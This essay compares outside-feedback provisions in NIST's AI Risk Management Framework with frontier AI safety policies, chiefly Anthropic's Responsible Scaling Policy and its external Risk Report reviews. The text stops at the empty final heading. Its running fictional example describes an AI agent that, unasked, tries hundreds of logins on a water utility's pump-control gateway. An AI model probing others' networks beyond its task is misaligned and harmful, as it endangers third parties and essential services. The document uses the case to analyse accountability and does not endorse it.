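# Stakeholder engagement and outside feedback in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and in frontier AI safety frameworks

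## Background: two kinds of framework and five degrees of outside involvement

Stakeholder engagement, in AI risk management, means asking people outside the team that built a system what effects they expect from it, and using their answers. Organisations do this for reasons ranging from preventing harm to public relations, through formats such as interviews, surveys, community advisory boards and public comment on draft policies. *Stakeholder Engagement in the Context of AI*, a draft guide from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, lists ten formats.

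AI developers can use two kinds of framework to manage risk. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is general guidance from a US government agency, and it specifically provides for feedback from outsiders. A frontier AI safety framework is a policy that a company writes for itself about the worst harm its most capable models could do, and the outsiders involved are mostly experts the company chooses.

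### The AI Risk Management Framework

The general guidance is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), or AI RMF. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, and Congress directed it to develop the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary. NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector and for any use of AI, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool can apply it as readily as the firm that trained the model.

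NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers identifying a system's setting, the people it will affect and the harm it could do. Measure covers testing for those risks and tracking them, and Manage covers deciding which to act on and how. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories. Govern 5.1, for example, concerns feedback from people outside the development team. NIST warns in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions are not a checklist, and it lets users choose the parts that suit their needs and resources. NIST also offers a companion Playbook of suggested practical steps, and is now revising version 1.0 of the framework.

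NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to reach its objectives. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Where no law or sector guideline sets a limit, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. However, where "catastrophic risks are present", NIST says development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage them. Because the framework is voluntary, the organisation also judges whether such risks are present.

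### Frontier safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a frontier safety framework as a corporate policy that outlines how the company manages risk and explains why these practices keep risk at an acceptable level. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

Most of these policies use if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it, usually before release and often during training. If a model comes close to having it, the company has promised tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and stronger barriers against misuse. If the company cannot put these protections in place, most of the policies provide for halting release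 or development. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the three threats they cover most often.

Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic harm as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that could not have happened without it. It left bias, toxicity and misinformation to its other work. METR notes that Cohere's framework also covers discriminatory outputs and insecure code. A chatbot that gives thousands of people wrong advice about their welfare benefits falls within the scope of the AI RMF, but it would not trigger anything under most frontier frameworks.

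The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, defends the narrow scope. It argues that extreme harms could arrive fast and prove irreversible, so developers must prepare before they have seen any. Unlike nuclear engineers, developers have no accident record from which to calculate probabilities, so they rely on expert consultation and on threat modelling, which traces how an attacker might use a model to cause a disaster. The Forum adds that people across jurisdictions generally recognise these dangers, while culture may shape how they see other AI risks. This is a fair reason not to consult the public on whether a harm such as a pandemic matters, but it does not settle how large a chance of one a company may take for the sake of a model's benefits. The Forum concedes that this decision "requires inclusive public discourse".

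The idea of such policies developed in 2023. Anthropic credits it to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, and describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Six companies, including Anthropic, published safety policies for the summit Britain hosted that November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

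At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the following summit in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the AGORA policy archive, records their joint commitments, two of which concern outsiders. The companies agreed to set their thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework. A company could fully meet this second commitment without involving the public, as long as it said so.

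Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It also listed six signatories, including Mistral AI, that still had none. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. As American and European deadlines approached, five leading companies issued fuller versions, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes them for sometimes lacking truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

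Companies can also rewrite these documents, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk. In both kinds of framework, the organisation that creates the risk also sets its own tolerance for it unless a law intervenes, so whom it listens to when setting that tolerance matters more.

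### Expert, stakeholder, affected community, public

"Outsider" covers people with very different reasons to be heard. An expert has knowledge that the company needs. A stakeholder has an interest in what happens, and the term includes customers, investors and regulators as well as people whom a system might harm. Affected communities are the groups who bear a system's effects. NIST's *Appendix A* notes that they need not interact with the system. For example, when a bank clerk uses software that turns down an applicant, the applicant is affected without being the user. The public is everybody, including people who belong to no organised group and have never thought about the matter.

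A university biosecurity specialist who spends a week trying to get a model to help with a dangerous virus is an outsider to the company that developed it. The company needs her because few of its engineers could tell a workable laboratory protocol from nonsense, and in its first policy Anthropic planned to settle its biological threat models in consultation with such experts. But she does not represent the people a pandemic would kill. They did not choose her and cannot replace her, and she may not know what risks they would accept. Her training lets her estimate how much the model would help a novice obtain a pathogen, but it gives her no special standing to judge whether faster drug discovery is worth that danger.

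With most AI systems, an organisation can identify the affected community. A hiring tool, for example, affects job applicants, and associations can speak for some of them. A catastrophe of the size that frontier frameworks address could reach almost anyone, so the affected community is nearly the same group as the public, though some people face more risk than others. Pandemics, for instance, kill the old and the poor at higher rates. No association represents everyone who might die in such a catastrophe, so a company that wanted to hear from them would need another way to choose whom to ask.

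### Five degrees of involvement

Outsiders can have more or less to do with a decision. Five degrees are enough to sort the cases.

Disclosure is the lowest degree of outside involvement: the company publishes what it intends to do or has found. The duty to publish a framework under Senate Bill 53 is an example. Readers can criticise the document in the press or take it to a legislator, but publication alone gives them no channel to the company.

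In external review, outside experts assess the company's safety claims. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits. Reviewers can also work without any role in a company's own process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, assessed all twelve published frameworks against common criteria. How much a review can uncover depends heavily on access, because an auditor who sees test results can catch things that a reader of policy documents cannot.

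Consultation means asking outsiders for their views without a duty to follow them. NIST consulted outsiders on the AI RMF through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST reports that their input informed the final text, and consulting bodies normally promise no more than that.

In deliberation, lay people receive evidence, discuss it with one another and reach a considered judgement. This takes participants more effort, but quick answers can mislead. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), a study of federal social programmes in American cities, describes survey after survey in which poor mothers chose small playgrounds as their top priority. Most of them did not know what else was available. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was a possible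 option. A poll about catastrophic AI risk would have the same weakness if respondents had never heard what a company could do to reduce the risk, or at what cost.

A shared decision gives outsiders a formal part in the outcome, so the organisation cannot proceed on its own. Ireland used deliberation and then a shared decision to change its abortion law. A Citizens' Assembly of ordinary people heard medical and legal experts over several weekends and recommended reform in 2017. Parliament could have ignored that recommendation, but the constitution could change only if voters approved parliament's proposal in a referendum, which they did in May 2018. In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised to take input and explain themselves, but not to share decisions.

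### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's famous article uses a stricter scale, a ladder of eight rungs that ranks citizen participation by how much power citizens have over the result. She did not count the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials use them to win people over or to "cure" them. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak and even advise while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens negotiate with officials or outvote them only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

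On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, disclosure corresponds to the rung she calls informing, and consultation to the rung of the same name. Shared decision begins at partnership. Deliberation has no fixed rung because its place depends on what the organiser has promised to do with the verdict. External review does not fit on the ladder because Arnstein was measuring the power of citizens without money or influence, a group that does not include professional auditors. A review may force a company to change its plans without giving those citizens any more power.

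Arnstein called participation without a transfer of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Partnership on AI takes a milder view. It holds that different forms of engagement serve different goals and need not form a hierarchy, and that an organisation should decide what it wants to learn before choosing a method. Arnstein's own cases lend some support to each side. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a finished funding proposal to a hostile crowd of 300 residents and called for a show of hands on each part, which an observer compared to asking who was in favour of motherhood. In Denver, planners believed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two groups agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

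Arnstein placed both episodes on the same rung, consultation, although one changed a programme and the other mainly made people angry. The degree of involvement is therefore too coarse a measure on its own, and Arnstein acknowledged that there might be 150 rungs in reality.

### Four questions for every case

The remaining differences are whom the organisation asks, what it asks about, at what stage it asks, and what must follow from the answer. In New Haven, officials asked the right people, but only after writing the proposal, and nothing had to follow from the vote. In Denver, residents had knowledge that the planners lacked, and they shared it while the plan could still change.

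The same questions distinguish the two AI examples. NIST invited any interested party to comment on the text of its guidance before publication, and decided the final wording itself. Anthropic consulted a small number of specialists on how a model might assist a biological attack while it was still developing its tests for the next level of danger, and it also kept the final decision. Both count as consultation, but NIST heard from people who might disagree about the purpose of the guidance. Anthropic asked its specialists for help with a technical problem and did not ask them how much risk the public should bear.

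## What the AI RMF asks organisations to do with outside feedback

Provisions on outside feedback appear in all four functions of the AI RMF, mostly in fourteen subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result that an organisation should reach, such as a working policy or a written record, but does not prescribe a method.

In a fictional example, an AI company runs an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. A regional water utility, which is not a customer, finds several hundred failed login attempts on the gateway that its engineers use to control pumping stations from home. The attempts do not disrupt the water supply. The utility traces the traffic to the AI company's servers, and its security manager writes to tell the company that the agent has probed the utility's network.

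### Receiving the report and ruling on it

Govern 5 covers engagement. In Govern 5.1, NIST looks for policies and practices to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback about how the system might affect individuals and society, from people outside the team that developed or deployed it. To collect the utility's report, the company needs a contact point that non-customers can use, since a help desk that first asks for an account number would turn the security manager away. Someone then has to check the agent's logs, rank the report above a customer's complaint about slow replies, and get it to people who can change the agent.

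Before the report reaches the engineers, somebody decides whether the complaint is sound and what it warrants. Feedback that has been through this step is what Govern 5.2 calls "adjudicated", and the engineers regularly build it into the design. Without this step, they could both tighten and loosen the same control, because a paying customer may have complained in the same week that the agent refuses to scan a network the customer owns.

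However, NIST does not specify who adjudicates, by what standard, or whether the utility learns the result. The way NIST handles feedback on its own guidance hints at what it has in mind. In the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), NIST invited interested parties to submit changes to the Playbook "for adjudication on a rolling basis" and planned to review them twice a year. That pace suits a guidance document, but a company that took six months to rule on a report of intrusion would leave the utility exposed.

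NIST's Playbook gives more detail on its *Govern* page, which lists five mechanisms that a company might adopt under Govern 5.1: recourse for faulty outputs, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults), human-centred design, user research, and participatory engagement with people who may suffer harm. User research would miss the utility, because nobody there uses the agent. A bug bounty could work if its rules covered harmful behaviour as well as software flaws. NIST refers readers to one that Twitter ran for algorithmic bias.

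The Playbook also recommends that engagement begin when an organisation commissions a system and continue until the end of the system's life. It says the people who run the engagement should know participatory methods and be able to translate what they hear for engineers. NIST suggests consulting subject experts "as a complement to participatory findings", whereas frontier companies mostly start with the experts. NIST also warns that organisations which treat engagement as mere consultation may end up "participation washing". Arnstein made much the same complaint fifty years earlier and proposed giving citizens power, while NIST recommends that the organisation be open about the purpose of the engagement.

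For Govern 5.2, NIST suggests giving all relevant AI actors "meaningful opportunities" to comment on design and implementation. It also suggests policies for approving, conditionally approving or rejecting a system, and for retiring a system early if the organisation cannot reasonably reduce its risks. None of these is a procedure for adjudicating feedback, so the company in the example would have to create its own.

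### Whether the utility is an "AI actor"

NIST's usual term for the people an organisation should hear from is "relevant AI actors". NIST takes its basic definition of AI actors from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". It is not obvious that the water utility qualifies, since it owned the gateway but played no active role in that lifecycle.

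Appendix A of the AI RMF settles the point in the utility's favour, because NIST includes under "Additional AI actors" all individuals, groups, communities and organisations that a system affects "directly or indirectly". Two of the fourteen subcategories confirm this by referring to relevant AI actors "including affected communities". The appendix also lists members of impacted communities, alongside data scientists and product managers, among the people who take part in AI design.

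The general public's position is weaker. It appears under the same heading in Appendix A, but NIST adds that the public may provide the motivation for "actions taken by the AI actors", which implies that the public is not one of those actors. This inconsistency seems to come from editing. The initial draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (March 2022), named the general public as one of four stakeholder groups and referred to motivating "the other stakeholders", which counted the public among them. None of the fourteen subcategories in version 1.0 mentions the general public, so the procedure gives no role to a person whom no system has yet affected and who belongs to no organised group.

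Even affected communities do not have the same role as developers. NIST's *Audience* (2023), the part of the framework on its intended readers, separates a primary audience, who build, deploy and evaluate systems and manage their risks, from a second audience who inform them, including advocacy groups, end users and potentially impacted communities. NIST writes that this second audience can "designate boundaries for AI operation". The utility might well want such a boundary, for example that no agent may attempt to log in to industrial control equipment, but no subcategory commits the company to respecting a boundary set by an outsider.

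### Before release

Under Map 1.6, relevant AI actors supply and understand a system's requirements early in its life. NIST's example of a requirement is that a system "shall respect the privacy of its users". A water engineer might have proposed that the agent shall never try a password on a system without its owner's authorisation.

The company could not have asked this utility, because nobody knew before release which network the agent would probe. It would have had to ask an association of utilities, or a few operators willing to speak for the rest. A general-purpose agent might reach a utility, a hospital or a school, and the company has to choose which of them to approach. NIST also leaves that choice to the company, saying that the extent of outside engagement "may vary" with the system's risk level, the make-up of the internal team and the organisation's own policies.

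Under Map 5.1, staff estimate how likely each effect is and how large it would be. They can base the estimates on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback "or other data". The "or" means a company could complete the estimates without asking anybody outside, though they would probably be poor. The company can count how often its agent tries passwords, but only the utility knows whether an intruder at that gateway could change the chlorine dose or merely read a pressure gauge.

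Map 5.2 also calls for practices and personnel to support regular engagement and take in feedback about unanticipated effects. In the example, a named employee would be responsible for dealing with people like the security manager. After this work, staff should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST also expects organisations to repeat the Map function as risks and capabilities change, so the company should revisit its estimate when it receives the utility's letter, even though the system has already been released.

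### Testing

The company had presumably tested the agent, perhaps by measuring how often it refused explicit requests to break into a network, and the agent may have done well. But the utility reported an intrusion that nobody had requested, so that test measured the wrong thing. NIST warns of this sort of failure when it says that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real settings. Under Measure 1.2, the organisation regularly reassesses its metrics and safeguards, taking account of reports of errors and of possible effects on affected communities.

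Under Measure 1.3, the reassessment is done by internal experts who were not front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both. They may consult domain experts, users, outside AI actors and affected communities. The company could therefore ask its own security researchers to lead the work and consult the utility.

Only Measure 3.3 provides for a standing complaints channel. End users and impacted communities should be able to report problems and "appeal system outcomes", and the organisation should feed their reports into its evaluation metrics. The company might count confirmed reports of unauthorised access per month and treat a rise as a failed test. The right of appeal is harder to apply. A rejected loan applicant can ask a person to reconsider the system's decision, but the utility has received no decision from the agent that it could contest. If the company ruled that the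 login attempts were harmless, the utility would want to appeal against that ruling, but NIST provides only for appeals against what a system does, not against the company's rulings.

Under Measure 4, the organisation consults outsiders about whether its tests work. In 4.1, it consults domain experts and end users when choosing its methods. In 4.2, it uses input from domain experts and relevant AI actors to check whether the system performs as intended. The utility's control engineers would qualify as experts, but a householder who drinks the water would not. Measure 4.3 covers improvements and declines in performance found through consultation or field data. For example, after changing the agent, the company would ask the utility whether the login attempts had stopped and record the answer.

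### After release

Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that includes ways to capture and evaluate input from users and other relevant AI actors. The plan should also cover appeal and override, incident response, recovery, and taking a system out of service. Such a plan lets someone block the agent from the utility's network today, before anyone knows why the agent went there. Under Manage 4.2, the organisation builds measurable improvements into later updates and regularly engages interested parties as it does so.

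The most valuable provision for outsiders may be Manage 4.3, which covers telling relevant AI actors, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. Under it, the company would tell the utility what the agent did and how far it got. It would also search its logs for other targets and warn them. A small utility without a security manager may never have noticed an intruder, so it could not report one. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations consider sharing incident information with affected communities and public databases such as the AI Incident Database.

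NIST expects organisations to seek feedback from many people, on many subjects and at many stages, but it expects much less of them once they have it. Six of the fourteen subcategories call for documentation of some kind, which gives an auditor something to inspect. None calls for a reasoned reply to the person who complained, or for publication of the feedback. The utility is guaranteed an explanation only if the company accepts that an incident took place.

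### How an organisation can do less

The AI RMF is voluntary, so a company could adopt Govern 1, leave out Govern 5, and still claim to follow the framework. Even a company that adopts every subcategory can avoid speaking to outsiders, because two passages allow it.

Under Measure 1.3, the organisation consults outside actors and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". According to NIST's Playbook, the organisation's leadership sets that tolerance. Leaders who are willing to run large risks can therefore decide that consultation is unnecessary, without hearing from the people who would have objected. In the example, executives who regard occasional stray login attempts as a normal consequence of running agents would not need to consult any utility about the next assessment.

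Some limit of this kind seems sensible, since a firm whose software sorts holiday photographs should not have to convene a community panel for each update. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, argued in its comments on the second draft that systems that analyse weather data, for example, do not affect people in the way that hiring tools do, and that applying the same requirements to both would burden organisations with no corresponding benefit. But NIST tied consultation to the organisation's risk tolerance, which may be highest where outsiders could be harmed most, when it could have tied it to the severity of the possible harm. The condition does not apply to Measure 3.3 or Manage 4.3, so affected communities can still make complaints and be told of incidents whatever the organisation's tolerance.

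The other gap is Govern 5.1's phrase "external to the team", which, read literally, includes colleagues from other departments. The company could therefore answer the utility's letter by asking its own infrastructure specialists for their views and counting those as the outside feedback. These colleagues may spot what the developers missed, but they work for the same employer, may gain from the same product launch, and have never seen the pumping station.

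NIST's wording elsewhere supports both readings of Govern 5.1. Another part of the Core refers to "AI actors outside the organization", a clearer phrase for outsiders that NIST did not use in Govern 5.1. But the introduction to the Map function also uses "external to the team", then immediately mentions external collaborators, end users and potentially impacted communities. The Playbook entry for Govern 5.1 likewise concerns communities that may be harmed. NIST most likely meant to include outsiders, but its wording allows a company to consult only its own staff.

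### How the wording changed in 2022

The second draft, which NIST released in August 2022, was firmer in several places. Version 1.0 followed in January 2023. The table compares their main provisions on engagement.

| Provision | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.1 | Diverse team "including internal and external personnel" | Diverse team, with no mention of external personnel |
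| Govern 5.1 | "external stakeholder feedback" | Feedback from "those external to the team" |
| Map, introduction | The function "necessitates" engagement with external stakeholders | Engagement with people outside the team "enhanced" the function |
| Measure 1.2 | No mention of affected communities | Adds reports of errors and possible effects on affected communities |
| Measure 1.3 | Consultation of outsiders and affected communities, without a condition | Consultation "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" |
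| Measure 3.3 | Absent | Channel for reporting problems and appealing outcomes |
| Manage 4.3 | Absent | Notice of incidents to affected communities |

NIST therefore loosened its provisions on whom an organisation consults while adding ways for affected people to complain and hear about incidents. A utility with a complaint is better off under version 1.0, but one that wanted to advise the company before anything went wrong was better off under the draft.

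The change to Govern 5.1 may also be smaller than it looks. In the March draft, NIST used "external stakeholders" for trade groups, standards bodies, advocacy groups and civil society organisations, and listed the general public separately. The August version of Measure 1.3 still treated "external stakeholders and affected communities" as separate groups. So the old phrase meant feedback from outside the company, but not necessarily from the people the system might harm.

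NIST does not appear to have published an explanation for the new wording. Part of the change seems to be a matter of vocabulary, because the August draft uses "stakeholder" throughout, while the Core of version 1.0 drops the word and usually uses "AI actors" or "interested parties" instead. That could explain the change to Govern 5.1, but it cannot explain the condition added to Measure 1.3, which limits consultation.

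NIST promised to publish all comments on the draft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that affected communities must have more than a "consultative" role and should be key decision-makers throughout a system's life, which amounts to partnership or higher on Arnstein's ladder. ITI more modestly asked NIST to acknowledge the lack of industry consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" and to state that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high.

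Version 1.0 contains the measurement phrase almost word for word, and NIST also states that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. Other commenters may have asked for the same things, so the match does not prove that ITI's letter was the cause. Version 1.0 shows no comparable sign of the ACLU's main recommendation. Communities may be consulted, report problems and be told about incidents, but no subcategory gives them the power to make decisions. ITI had also repeatedly asked for criteria to help organisations set their risk thresholds, but NIST left those to each organisation.

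An individual reviewer at Avanade, a technology consultancy, may also have had some influence. The reviewer complained that NIST's August draft paid almost no attention to communication with users and affected stakeholders. NIST added the provision on telling affected communities about incidents in the next version.

On its web page about taking part in the development of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST reports that it considered all suggestions. Because the drafts and comments are public, outsiders can at least compare what people asked for with what NIST did. NIST does not ask companies for anything similar in the framework. If the AI company had dealt with the utility as NIST dealt with its commenters, it would have published the letter and the resulting change on a website.

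### Catastrophic risk and who sets the tolerance

The AI RMF contains little about catastrophe, although some researchers had pressed NIST on it. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and colleagues, 2022) recommended that organisations report on factors that could lead to catastrophic risk, and called for a later supplement with guidance for general-purpose AI. In comments on the second draft, UC Berkeley researchers supported NIST's passage on identifying the risks that call for "the most urgent prioritization".

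In version 1.0, catastrophic risk is one of three grounds for halting a system, along with significant harm that is imminent and severe harm that is already occurring. NIST does not define "catastrophic" in that passage or set a probability at which such a risk counts as present. The failed logins at the pumping station hurt nobody and broke nothing, so severe harm was not occurring. Whether an agent that tries passwords on water systems presents a catastrophic risk depends on how often it does so and what would happen if it succeeded. The company would make that judgement, and Govern 5 does not oblige it to ask the utility first.

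In the same passage on priorities, NIST suggests that systems which interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data may deserve lower initial priority than systems that deal with people. It adds that such systems can still have downstream safety consequences. Organisations could therefore give too low a priority to an agent that works through networks with little human contact, until someone considers its possible effects on services such as the water supply.

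NIST's wording gave outsiders a smaller role in setting risk tolerance in version 1.0 (January 2023) than in the initial draft (March 2022). The draft held that risk thresholds "should be set through policies and norms" that system owners, organisations, industries, communities or regulators could establish. In version 1.0, the policies and norms of much the same groups can only influence an organisation's tolerance. The organisation's leadership makes the decision to commission or deploy a system, though NIST writes that it should be "informed by a broad set of interested parties", which can include communities.

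NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where the problem of specifying risk tolerances remains unresolved. That describes frontier AI fairly well, given the lack of clear methods that the *International AI Safety Report* update noted. The AI RMF gives a company a detailed way to learn from a water utility that its agent is misbehaving, but the company must still use its own judgement, informed by whomever it chose to hear, to decide how much danger to water supplies is worth accepting in return for useful agents.

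### The revision now under way

NIST planned to update version 1.0 and expected to hold a formal review, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House directed NIST to remove from the framework references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A notice on NIST's website, above the *Executive Summary* (2023), records this instruction and states that a revised version is in progress. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

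None of the fourteen engagement subcategories contains any of the three subjects, so NIST could carry out the instruction and leave Govern 5 unchanged. The instruction does apply to some nearby text. Govern 3 covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and says that a diverse team should inform decisions about risk. Appendix A lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility next to members of impacted communities among the people who take part in design. If an editor deleted that whole phrase, the list would no longer include those communities, as it does in version 1.0.

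The Playbook is more exposed to the White House's instruction because its entry for Govern 5.1 advises organisations to check that they have considered feedback from historically excluded populations, disabled people, older people and people with poor internet access, and it mentions environmental concerns. It is unknown whether NIST thinks the instruction covers this entry, and its notice does not mention Govern 5. The 2022 drafts show that a few words can decide whether a company has to consult anyone outside, so a body like the water utility will want to check the revised text for the condition in Measure 1.3 and the references to affected communities in Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.3.

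## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from expert input to external review

NIST lets each organisation decide how much danger is acceptable after consulting people of its own choosing. Anthropic makes that decision about its most capable models under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2024 the company has given outside experts a growing role in checking its reasoning, and in October 2026 six of them moved into its offices. Members of the public, who would suffer if that reasoning were wrong, have gained access to more published material but little else.

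### How the outside role grew

At first, Anthropic used outside experts as advisers. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company added their input to its assessments of capabilities and safeguards in version 2.0, in October 2024. In version 2.2 (2025), which took effect the following May, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protective measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic itself decided which levels were acceptable, although outside experts could help measure the risks.

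Anthropic also decided when to change its promises. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the third level in May 2025 without the detailed definition it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's website linked to a marked-up copy showing the change, but the main version history did not mention it.

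Outsiders who object to a change to the policy still have no formal way to stop or delay it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Anthropic does not have to publish the new text before the day it takes effect. NIST, by comparison, took public comments on two drafts of the AI RMF before finalizing the text.

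The biggest change came in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to hold its models to an acceptable level of risk whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

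With the same version, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which it must now issue every three to six months. The reports describe how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, what its tests found, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic also committed to having outside organisations review some of the reports. Under version 3.2, which followed in April, the Trust can request a review and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

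### When Anthropic must obtain a review

Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities were improving at twice the earlier rate and automated research was a plausible cause.

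A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition.

Linking compulsory review to redaction is reasonable, because any competent critic can examine a report with nothing important blacked out. But the capability condition covers only AI research, so Anthropic could have a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, black out most of the evidence, and still have no duty to call in a reviewer. The Trust could close this gap by requesting a review of any report, in public or in private. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not yet requested one.

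The rule also depends on Anthropic's own assessment of its progress. The Next Web reported that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On 5 November 2026, METR published a different estimate after several months of work with the company's internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

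That central estimate is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold. Based on her colleagues' report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Under the policy, only Anthropic's own conclusion triggers a compulsory review. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

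### What a reviewer sees and what Anthropic must do

Reviewers must have significant experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with its staff. These conditions are sensible for an auditor, but they would exclude almost anyone representing patients, port workers or residents near a laboratory, since such people are rarely experts in testing AI models.

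Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The company will "usually" also ask trusted outside experts for feedback at this point. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The report goes to the board and the Trust, and an external reviewer must receive it within a week. Anthropic asks for public comments within thirty days.

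The reviewer therefore starts after the executives have made their decision, when the public is already using many of the models in the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust examine the report, and may later make this a requirement.

Reviewers see nearly all of the report, because Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. But the report is the company's own account of the risk, and the policy does not guarantee reviewers access to models, raw data or staff. It mentions "some time" for answering their follow-up questions. Anthropic can also divide the chapters among reviewers with different expertise, as long as each chapter has at least one reviewer.

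Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish a written judgement on whether the information is sufficient, whether the reasoning is sound, which claims the reviewer disputes, and how the company could reduce the risks further. It also asks the reviewer whether the redactions in the public version were fair. Reviewers must keep trade secrets and national security information confidential, but can otherwise publish what they want, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

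The policy does not require Anthropic to reply to the review, adopt any recommendation or withdraw a model. The company calls the practice an experiment and says it wants reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees. It is relying on the risk of embarrassment, which can work on a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors. Employees may be better placed than outside readers to apply pressure, because at least 200 of them receive the complete report. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate. The policy sets up no such process for outsiders, such as the water utility in the earlier example.

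About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting level of risk was acceptable.

### A completed review

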